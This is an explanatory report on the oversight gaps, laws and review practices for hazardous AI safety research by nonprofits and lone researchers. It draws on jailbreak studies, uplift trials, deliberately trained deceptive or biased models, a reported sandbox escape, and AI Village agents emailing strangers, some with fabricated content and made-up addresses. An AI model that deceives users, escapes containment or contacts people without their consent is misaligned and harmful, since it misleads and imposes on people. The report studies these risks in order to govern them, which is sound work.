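# Who reviews hazardous AI safety research outside universities and frontier labs

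## Hazardous AI safety research and the people who do it outside large institutions

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of this research is itself hazardous. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen requires asking it for that help, and testing its safeguards requires trying to break them. Universities and frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models) have committees and security staff who can review risky work before it starts or before its results are released. But much of the research comes from outside researchers, who work alone or in small nonprofits and other independent groups. Many of them have no ethics board or security office.

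### The kinds of study

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Active Site, a research group in the same city. It tests AI agents, which are models that can run software and search the web. One task is to design DNA fragments, another is to write code for a laboratory robot, and a third probes the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The team gave eight models ten attempts at each task and paid experienced biologists to try the same tasks, which took them 175 hours in all. Every model that agreed to answer beat the median biologist. Three of the eight refused the supplier-check task every time, although the team had worded the prompt to hide its purpose.

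In a jailbreak study, the researcher tries to make a model's safeguards fail. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in Berkeley, ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and worked out what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cheapest such jailbreak cost $24 to find. FAR.AI found none for two of the models and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

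Neither sort of test shows what a person could do with the model's help. For that, researchers run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a risky task with an AI model and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple measure, the score with AI divided by the score without it. A result of 1 means the model adds nothing. If people score zero unaided and something with the model, the ratio runs to infinity, and the authors treat that as a warning flag of its own. A team from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 biology novices and gave them computer-based problems, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a ratio of roughly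 3.4. (The paper's headline figure, 4.16, appears to compare odds rather than percentages.)

Some researchers train bad behaviour into a model on purpose. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse, and use it to test whether tools for inspecting models can find a known fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three medical biases, one of which steers the model towards lower doses for Asian patients, and put the trained models online for anyone to download. They work at Northeastern University, but researchers outside large institutions do similar work. Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes, and it began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sorts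 such experiments by risk and puts the Betley experiment in its high-risk class.

Some studies release autonomous agents on the open internet to see what they do. In AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals and interact with real websites and people.

### Why outside researchers matter

These groups are much smaller than the companies whose models they test, but the companies rely on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported results on the ABC-Bench tasks in the documents that accompany their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses two of SecureBio's tests to measure how well the model understands risky biology. Beam scored 61% on the test about human pathogens, and SecureBio estimates that a score of 31% is better than the median expert's. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long and complicated a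 task an AI agent can finish by itself. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* it describes developers patching the flaws that independent testers find.

When developers evaluate their own safeguards, they usually compare a new model with their previous one, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not how they compare with a competitor's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, add that developers also grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reputation to protect. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the argument partly supports Gleave's own line of work, but it describes the incentive fairly.

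Lone researchers are harder to count, but some take part in serious research. One of the people behind Active Site's laboratory trial gives "Independent" as an affiliation. Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research training programme MATS, reported a jailbreak to Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025. The report included redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This left an individual with dangerous information, no institutional support and nobody obvious to give it to.

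### Five harms

A reviewer of all this work would have to look for five different harms, and the expertise needed to spot one doesn't help much in spotting another.

Harm to participants is the most familiar risk, and in this field it arises mainly in uplift studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, in which novices gave written consent and completed safety training before handling live cells in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the grade for moderately hazardous organisms. Volunteers face less risk in studies done at a keyboard, though hours of violent or disturbing text can still upset them.

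Volunteers' consent does not protect third parties. If an AI model teaches volunteers well, some of them will leave knowing how to do something dangerous and might later hurt someone else. This is one reason why Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to use harmless stand-in tasks. However, performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance on the real task, so a reviewer who insists on a safer task may get a less informative study. Third parties also bear most of the risk from autonomous agents, since the strangers an agent writes to never agreed to take part, and from the release of badly behaved models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* points out that a person using the insecure-code model would have no sign that it differed from an ordinary assistant.

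Hazardous research can also lead to accidents. In a laboratory these are spills and infections. The software equivalent is a model escaping the sealed environment (the "sandbox") in which its testers meant to keep it, and according to FAR.AI, one leading developer has publicly disclosed such an escape. An outside group with a handful of engineers has no obvious reason to expect to do better at preventing one. Software studies can also involve physical experiments. To check one of their results, Liu and colleagues had a model write instructions for a physical robot, which assembled DNA from a commercial kit on all three attempts.

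Hazardous research projects can be targets for theft. Thieves may want samples and reagents from a biology lab, or a model without safeguards, a file of working jailbreaks or the private answers to a test from an AI project. The thief may also be someone who works on the project. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher with no well-paid, legitimate way to report a jailbreak might sell it on a black market.

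The last harm is the information hazard, in which true information spreads and someone uses it to do damage. For example, anyone can use a jailbreak posted on social media until the developer fixes it. Less obviously, a paper can be hazardous even if it contains no instructions. Zhang and colleagues concede that showing that novices can match experts may draw the wrong sort of attention. They published aggregate results without operational detail, arguing that concealment would leave governments unable to respond to an already growing risk. Liu and colleagues left out the prompt for their supplier-check task and judged that the benefits of publishing the rest outweighed the risk. Withholding material in this way is sensible, but it doesn't eliminate the hazard, because the prompt is still on somebody's server and could be stolen.

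In rough terms, the harms fall on the studies like this:

| Kind of study | Participants | Third parties | Accident | Theft | Information hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Slight | Slight | Slight, unless the work moves into a laboratory | Private questions and answers | High |
| Jailbreak study | Slight | High if a jailbreak leaks before a fix | Slight | Working jailbreaks | High |
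| Uplift study | High in a laboratory, lower at a keyboard | Skills that volunteers take home | High in a laboratory | Samples, reagents, chat logs | Moderate |
| Training of badly behaved models | None | High if the model is released | Misbehaviour outside the test | The model itself | Moderate: the training recipe |
| Agents on the open internet | None recruited | High | High | Accounts and passwords | Slight |

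### What universities and frontier labs have

At a university, different committees are responsible for different harms. The institutional review board (IRB), or ethics board, reviews research on people to protect the participants. It looks at how researchers recruit volunteers, what they tell them and what could go wrong for them, and it can refuse permission. The law requires its approval for only some studies. A biosafety committee tries to prevent accidents with hazardous organisms by checking that the laboratory, equipment and training suit the organism.

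A third body handles dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research whose results someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no change. Brown University's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Research with Pathogens* describes one such body under US federal policy. Its members, at least five, come from Brown's biosafety committee. They decide whether a project falls within the policy, weigh its risks against its benefits and help the researcher write a plan for containing the risks. The plan must include procedures for accidental release, exposure, theft and misuse. If an experiment turns out to fall under the policy after it has begun, all research in that laboratory must stop while the university's biological safety officer works out what to do.

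A university covers most of the list on paper, but in practice its coverage of AI work is thin. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a proposal for giving ethics bodies a veto over AI systems, says IRBs have no authority over risks to people outside the study, harms to society, dual-use concerns or what others later do with the findings. IRB members may also not understand the data, methods or risks of computer security research, according to *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), which notes that some past studies raised no concerns at the IRB and met ethical objections only at peer review. The dual-use body has the broadest view of misuse, but its reviews are built around organisms. Brown's self-assessment form, for example, is for researchers who work with listed agents and toxins or with potential pandemic pathogens. A study of jailbreaks or of a medical model with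 a planted bias has no volunteers and no organisms, so it is hard to see which of the three committees would ever hear of it.

Frontier labs have roughly the opposite strengths. To catch theft and software accidents, a security review checks who can reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether the test environment is properly sealed and which staff may see dangerous outputs. Harm to third parties and information hazards fall under the release review, in which the lab decides whether a model or a piece of research is safe to put out, and with what safeguards. These reviews can affect what a company does. Anthropic ran its own uplift trials on Claude Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues report that the results contributed to the company's decision to place the model under stricter protections. FAR.AI mentions a developer that delayed a launch until stronger biological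 and cyber safeguards were ready. The weakness is that the company is judging its own product. Labs are also not necessarily good at protecting volunteers, since people in industry, as well as at nonprofits, complain about the lack of formal ethics review.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Three interviewees, from nonprofits and industry, described the absence of ethics review as an obstacle to research on people, especially when the research is risky. This is limited evidence, and in the survey "ethics compliance" averaged only 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, far below lack of time at 2.6. But about seven in ten of those surveyed worked in academia, where researchers can normally apply to a review board, so the average is weak evidence about researchers who have no board.

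One of the three, a policy manager at a nonprofit, gets around the problem by paying for student fellowships at universities, which then provide the ethical oversight. This works well for studies with human participants, but it doesn't provide anyone to check whether a laptop full of jailbreaks is secure, whether an agent should have an email account, or whether part of a paper should be withheld from publication. A lone researcher may not even have a colleague to discuss these questions with. The organisation itself, an independent committee, the funder, the developer whose model is being tested, or the government could review them, but people who have thought hard about the problem disagree about which of these should do it.

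## What the law requires of an unaffiliated researcher

No federal statute in the United States requires approval for AI safety research as such. Unaffiliated researchers are still subject to rules written for other purposes, and whether a rule applies usually depends on who funds the work, whether it involves human participants and what organisms it uses.

### The Common Rule

The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule, which many federal departments and agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the wording in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institution that takes federal money for such research must assure the government in writing that it will comply. Before each non-exempt study begins, the institution must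 also certify that an IRB has approved it. The Food and Drug Administration has parallel rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them.

The Common Rule therefore does not require a nonprofit that is funded by private donations and has given no assurance to get anyone's approval before running an experiment on volunteers. Universities often apply the same procedures to privately funded studies by their own policy, so an outside group may come under review if it has a university co-author.

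The rule protects "human subjects", meaning living people about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The volunteers in an uplift study clearly qualify, because the study measures their performance. The biologists whom SecureBio paid to attempt its tasks probably qualify too. An expert who only writes the questions does not, and neither does a stranger later harmed by something the study produced. The rule is harder to apply to AI agents on the open internet. It counts communication between investigator and subject as interaction, but its drafters had human investigators in mind. It isn't clear that an email from an AI agent counts, or that researchers studying the agent are gathering information about the person it writes to.

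Some studies with human subjects are exempt, and two of the exemptions could fit an uplift study done on a computer. One covers educational tests, including tests of cognitive ability and achievement, if the researcher records the answers anonymously or if disclosing them would not harm the volunteer. The other covers "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults, such as an online game. These must be brief, harmless and painless, and the 13-hour problems in the study by SecureBio and Scale AI would be hard to call brief. All these conditions concern the volunteers' own safety, comfort, privacy and reputation rather than what they learn, so a study could teach novices something dangerous and still qualify.

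If a study does go to a full board, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2) limits what the board may weigh. The board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. It should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among those risks. The regulation's example is an effect on public policy, which suggests that the clause has the sensible purpose of preventing a board from blocking, say, a study of prison sentences because its members dislike the reforms that might follow.

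This clause excludes information hazards from the risks the board weighs. Suppose an uplift study finds that a certain way of questioning a chatbot lets novices complete a dangerous procedure. The volunteers have consented, and nobody has hurt them. The danger arises when a reader of the paper applies the finding, and the board is supposed to leave that out. It can still count the finding's value, including its help to defenders, in the study's favour.

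The same paragraph deals only with risks *to subjects*, and the victims of a later attack are not subjects, so a board would gain little by arguing, fairly, that misuse a week after publication is hardly "long-range". Boards must also have a procedure for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", which would cover a volunteer who caught an infection in the laboratory and passed it on at home. But that procedure concerns accidents during a study, not what readers do with its results. A university's officials can turn down a study that its IRB has approved, for reasons the IRB could not consider, but a researcher with no institution has no such officials.

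### State laws on privately funded research

The Common Rule leaves in place any state law that gives people more protection. Maryland, New York and Virginia have laws that cover private research, and these laws differ a good deal.

Maryland's law is the simplest. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025) reproduces the statute, which requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even where they would not otherwise apply. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained in a letter to the governor approving the bill that it closes the gap left by the funding test but keeps the federal exemptions. The letter also quotes federal advice that investigators should not decide that their own study is exempt, which is awkward for someone who works alone and has nobody else to decide. The state's Attorney General can ask a court to stop an unlawful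 study, unless federal officials are already acting or have decided that the case doesn't warrant an investigation. Anyone can ask for the minutes of an IRB's meetings, and the board must provide them within 30 days, minus any confidential material. Because Maryland adopts the federal regulations whole, it also adopts their clause on long-range effects.

Virginia has its own rules, in the *Human Research* chapter of the Code of Virginia. Any organisation that conducts human research, public or private, must set up a review committee, which must approve each project. Lone researchers must affiliate themselves with an institution that has a committee and submit to its review. Participants must consent in writing, in front of a witness. The committee must consider whether the researchers are competent and whether the design limits risks to participants, but the chapter does not require it to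 consider risks to anyone else.

Virginia exempts some anonymous surveys and educational tests. It also excludes research that is exempt under 45 CFR 46.101(b), but the revised Common Rule moved those exemptions to another section and left that paragraph empty. A court would probably read the reference as pointing to the new section, but a small group without a lawyer couldn't be sure.

New York's law sets broad requirements but defines human research narrowly. According to Justia's *Human Research Review Committees* (2020), every public or private institution that conducts human research must have a committee of at least five people approved by the state's health commissioner. Lone researchers must affiliate with such an institution, as in Virginia. The committee must decide whether the project is necessary, which is a wider question than anything in the Common Rule. But the New York State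 Senate's *Section 2441 Definitions* limits human research to work involving a "physical or psychological intervention by the researcher upon the body of the subject". An injection plainly fits this definition, but teaching a volunteer to culture cells probably does not. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot's coaching is a psychological intervention, though the words "upon the body" make that argument difficult. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2445*, the state's rules also do not apply to research that is subject to the federal rules and complies with them.

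### Rules for biological work

Federal rules on laboratory safety also depend on federal funding. Under National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines, institutions that work with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different sources) must register a biosafety committee, but only if they have NIH support. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft replacement that would cover a much wider range of biohazards, including natural disease agents and toxins, but it would still apply only as a condition of NIH awards.

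US policy on dual-use research changed in July, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). The new policy forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must check all their life-science research against this definition, including privately funded projects. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to do something equivalent, though failing to do so may count against them if they seek federal money later. A government working group is looking at privately funded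 research, but for now a private laboratory without federal life-science money does not have to follow the policy.

The policy's definition of serious consequences can include an information hazard, so federal officials may consider a risk that an IRB must leave out. But the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It applies once computer work leads to a plan to create or modify a dangerous agent. Asking a chatbot hundreds of virology questions therefore remains permissible, even at a university that depends on federal grants. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biology. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the field.

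A synthetic DNA policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 has the same gap. It will take full effect in October 2027. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, recipients of federal life-science money must buy from certified suppliers, who check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). Private laboratories and individuals may buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves both groups may screen everyone, but no law requires it to screen private customers.

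Some local governments are stricter than the federal government. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where SecureBio and Active Site work, the city passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA after a board made up mainly of lay residents reviewed the risks. The ordinance turned the NIH guidelines into local law for every laboratory in the city that does such research, according to a conference abstract from the American Public Health Association (APHA, 2000). Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) requires laboratories to hold permits, report to a city biosafety committee and pay for its staff. Nearby Newton also requires a permit, and a biosafety committee must inspect each laboratory every year. The Arlington Board of Health's *Biosafety and Recombinant DNA Regulations* (2012) cover all work with recombinant DNA or biological agents in the town. These local rules bind privately funded groups,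 but they regulate organisms and laboratories, and a permit does not show whether the volunteers understood what they were agreeing to.

### Laws that apply whoever pays

Several federal laws apply regardless of funding. The select-agent regulations cover a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must first register with the government, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. The regulations also cover genetic material from which someone could produce a listed virus, but not a file of chatbot answers about the virus.

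Export controls require a licence for sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which is a concern for research teams with members in several countries. The main set of controls, the Export Administration Regulations, generally excludes anything that is already public. This is perverse for managing information hazards, because a researcher may need a licence to share a sensitive protocol with one trusted colleague overseas but probably not to post it publicly.

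Weapons law depends largely on purpose. It is a federal crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to possess one of a type or quantity that peaceful purposes such as genuine research don't reasonably justify. Another statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the learner intends to use it for one. An honest researcher has no such intention or knowledge, so these laws deter malice well but do almost nothing to prevent carelessness, which is the more likely problem in a safety nonprofit.

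The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation. A researcher who types a jailbreak into a paid account has permission to use the service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using permitted access for an improper purpose does not by itself break the law's ban on exceeding authorised access. Most jailbreak studies are therefore probably safe from prosecution, though they may breach the company's terms of service. The case is harder if an autonomous agent gets into a stranger's account during an experiment, because whether its operators committed a crime would depend on what they intended, and they may not have intended that access.

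Of these laws, only the select-agent rules and export controls require a researcher to seek permission in advance, and neither involves judging whether the study is a good idea.

### Europe, Britain and the new state AI laws

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* explains that the ban applies to putting such a system on the market or into use, and that the Act exempts research and development before that point. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that a system built solely to research deceptive stimuli is exempt. The paper calls the result a "necessary but unstructured space". That seems right, because researchers could hardly build detectors for deceptive models if making such models were illegal, but the exemption sets no conditions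 on how to store a deceptive model or who should approve it.

The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so it applies to a person working alone on the same terms as a university. The Act excludes models developed and put into service *only* for scientific research, and a model that anyone can download may soon have other uses. The separate exclusion for testing before a product reaches the market does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a European version of AI Village could not rely on it.

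Britain has no general law requiring ethics review of research with volunteers. Statutes require it for some studies, such as trials of medicines and intrusive research on adults who cannot consent. The National Health Service requires it for research on its patients, and universities require it through their own policies and the terms of their grants. None of these rules covers a private group that pays healthy adults to work with a chatbot.

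British law regulates work with organisms more strictly than research on volunteers. Anyone who plans to genetically modify microorganisms must assess the risks and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before first using the premises. Anyone who keeps certain dangerous pathogens must notify the Home Office. Both duties apply regardless of who funds the work, so a private British laboratory has duties that an American one may not. Britain also has an unusual law, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Parliament added in 2019 that academic research can be an excuse, but it isn't obvious that "academic research" covers someone with no academic post who keeps a collection of successful jailbreaks.

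Two American states have passed laws specifically about advanced AI, and both are aimed at large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold for its main duties. A group that only tests other people's models does no training on that scale, and retraining an existing model on a few thousand examples, as Betley and colleagues did, takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

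### How the rules apply to three studies

Suppose an American nonprofit with no federal money and no university partner plans three projects. In the first, it pays novices to attempt laboratory procedures on genetically modified cells, and half of the novices get help from a chatbot. In the second, it writes a benchmark of harmful requests and runs jailbreaks against several commercial models. In the third, it trains an open model to deceive its users and puts that model online for other researchers.

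| Rule | Laboratory trial with paid novices | Jailbreak benchmark | Open release of a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | No, without federal support | No | No |
| State human-subject laws | Yes in Maryland and Virginia; doubtful in New York | No | No |
| Local recombinant-DNA rules | Yes, in Cambridge and some other places | No | No |
| Select-agent rules | Only if it uses a listed agent | No | No |
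| US dual-use policy | Encouraged at most | No | No |
| Export controls | Possibly, for controlled materials or methods | Possibly, for unpublished technical answers | Unlikely once the model is public |
| Computer-misuse law | No | Unlikely with an ordinary account | No |
| EU AI Act, if the work reaches Europe | Research exemption | Research exemption | Exemption uncertain after release |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No |

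The legal requirements for the laboratory trial depend mostly on where it takes place. In Baltimore the group would need an IRB, because Maryland applies the federal rules to everyone and handling live cells is hard to classify as a harmless intervention. In Richmond it would need a Virginia committee and witnessed consent forms. In Cambridge it would need the city's permit for the recombinant DNA, which protects the novices only from accidents. Funding matters almost as much. If an NIH grant paid for the same trial, the group would have to give an assurance, obtain IRB approval, set up a biosafety committee and check its plans against the dual-use policy. From October 2027 it would also have to buy its DNA from a certified supplier.

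Even the strictest of these places would not require anyone to examine the trial's main information hazard, the finding that a particular model makes novices competent. An IRB in Baltimore could insist on gloves, insurance and a clearer consent form, but asking the group to withhold a result would exceed its remit.

The jailbreak benchmark has no participants, so the Maryland law would not apply even if the group ran it there. If the group hired 50 members of the public to invent jailbreaks and compared their success rates, those people would be human subjects and the law would apply. The board would then review whether reading violent or disturbing answers might upset the participants, but not the jailbreaks themselves. Most of the group's legal risk comes from what it does with the answers. If a model produced controlled technical details, sharing them with a colleague abroad might need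 an export licence, and possessing them in Britain might need a reasonable excuse.

The deceptive model comes under the fewest rules of the three, although its release could affect the most people. While the model stays on the group's own computers, the EU exemption clearly covers it. Once it is online, its legal position in Europe depends on whether the group has put it on the market, which under the Act means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A nonprofit sharing a research model can reasonably argue that it has not done this. But a company could download the model and build it into a product, and would then be responsible for complying with the ban on harmful deception, perhaps without knowing that the model was trained to deceive. In the United States, someone harmed by the model could try suing the nonprofit for negligence, and the case might well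 be the first time anyone outside the group had examined its decision to release the model.

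## How recent outside studies were reviewed in practice

The law does not regulate most of this research, so the review a study gets depends mainly on what its researchers choose to arrange. Five recent studies ranged from having review by three separate committees to having no review that anyone has described.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 novices worked in Active Site's biosafety level 2 laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Most were undergraduates, and the study excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues set them five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that causes no disease. Participants had to work out which methods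 and materials to use. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

Three bodies reviewed the trial. Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the protocol and every later amendment. A biosafety committee approved them too, according to Active Site's own summary. An advisory board of ten experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which makes biosecurity grants, both funded the trial and each had a seat on this board. The paper states that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but people disagree about whether funders should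 sit on a board that authorises publication.

The three bodies had different information. Advarra had the protocol, so it could judge how the team would treat its volunteers, but an IRB that follows the federal rules does not consider what readers might later do with the results. It also could not have known exactly which models the volunteers would use, because OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and participants received both. The advisory board had the most information, since it advised on the plan and then considered the findings before anyone outside saw them. It was also the only one of the three explicitly responsible for considering information hazards.

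Much of the trial's safety came from its design rather than from any committee. The team kept the tasks biologically separate and chose low-risk materials, including a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* and human cells that had tested free of pathogens. Safety officers supervised the volunteers throughout. These precautions made the trial less realistic, and Hong and colleagues warn that success on the separate tasks would not show that someone could complete a whole reverse-genetics project alone.

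Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on cell culture, by 69% to 55%. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI's estimated benefit was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but AI could still have had a smaller, useful one.

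The result also made the board's decision about publication fairly easy, because an attacker gains little from learning that chatbots didn't help novices much. If the AI group had done several times better, the board would have had to weigh governments' need to know against the risk of publicizing the result, and nobody knows what it would have decided.

One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author lists IRB and ethics approval, task design and volunteer recruitment among the things that made the trial slow to set up, but doesn't give a separate cost for review. The author thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to such trials than a shortage of money, and most outside researchers have neither the staff nor the money.

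### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about work at a computer and got a much more worrying answer. Their novices attempted problems from eight biology tests. Ten participants had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long task. The headline odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

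The most sensitive-sounding task was a multi-step protocol for constructing a novel biological agent, which participants worked through only on a computer. AI made no clear difference on this task (the AI group scored 53% and the others 58%), perhaps because the team had given everyone the key scientific paper beforehand.

The paper names no review board. According to an appendix on ethics, the team told participants to keep personal details out of their notes, and participants agreed not to share the test questions. Someone may still have reviewed the study, but a reader has no way to find out. Four of the authors give addresses at Oxford or Berkeley, whose ethics boards could have reviewed it, and a company or nonprofit can hire an IRB without mentioning it in print.

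Most of the people who did the written tasks were in-person staff on an hourly wage. This would probably have interested an IRB, which normally asks whether employees who take part in a study feel free to refuse or to stop halfway, and whether a manager will see how they did. The paper doesn't answer these questions, though there may have been good answers.

Anyone who reviewed the plan in advance could have read the test questions but not the conversations that followed. Participants could question several models for hours and use one model's answers to challenge another's. The team's platform recorded these conversations, except those with one research tool, whose reports participants had to submit separately. The records made it possible to check afterwards what sensitive information the models had disclosed, but they then needed protecting too.

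The paper's only assessment of the information hazard is its authors' own argument for publishing. They thank colleagues at SecureBio and Scale AI for comments on the study, but those colleagues had some stake in its publication. Active Site had an outside board to authorise publication of a much less alarming result, probably because its volunteers were handling live cells and existing committees know how to look for physical danger. A study done on a computer looks safer, even when its findings are more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

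Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from an AI model's reading of the participants' written comments, and someone who never mentioned safeguards would count as having had no difficulty. The developers would presumably still have wanted to hear about the result early, but the paper does not mention whether anyone told them before publication.

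### AI Village

Participants in both of these studies at least knew they were in a study, unlike the strangers who heard from AI Village at Christmas 2025. On 22 December, Sage gave its ten agents a new goal of performing as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and scientists. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Sage's record of the week, they had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day and had received one confirmed positive response, from someone in the chair-caning business. (An AI model wrote this summary, which comes with a warning that it may contain mistakes.)

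One recipient was Rob Pike, who helped to create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), reconstructs what happened from the project's public logs. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in public code records, spent several sessions writing a six-paragraph tribute, and sent it on Christmas morning. Pike responded with a furious, largely profane post. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." to a similar email. Some onlookers blamed Anthropic, whose model had signed the email to Pike, although the company was not involved in the experiment.

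Sage set the goal itself, and neither its record of the week nor its later FAQ names an outside reviewer. A reviewer could not have read the emails in advance, because the agents chose the recipients and wrote the text as they went along. But a reviewer could have seen the problem in the instructions. Agents that needed confirmation from a variety of people, and were scored by the number of confirmations, would have to write to strangers. An ethics board that saw this plan would surely have asked how those strangers would agree to take part.

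It would also have had a question about privacy, because the email to Pike ended with a notice that conversations with the agent are posted publicly online by default. A recipient who replied, even to complain, could therefore become part of a public dataset.

Sage had also described a warning sign in a blog post on 21 November: four of its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, and many never arrived because the agents had made up the addresses. Willison thought Sage had drawn the wrong lesson by dwelling on the errors. Willison objected that no human had looked at the emails before they went out, and thought a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

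Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, quickly replied to Willison that the agents need real accounts because the project is meant to test how well they do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time but conceded that Sage "probably should have made this prompt change sooner". Gizmodo called the response "breezy". The recipients were mostly objecting to being used, rather than to the seconds it takes to delete a thank-you note, and Binksmith acknowledged that people had reacted more negatively than Sage had predicted.

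On 26 December, Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, and shortly afterwards it told them not to post code or comments on other people's software projects. It later introduced a formal review. According to the AI Village FAQ, an agent must now submit the recipient and the text to Sage's staff before contacting a real person. Staff approve the message only if it should provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Sage explains that agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, or didn't consider it at all. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first or to contact other AI systems.

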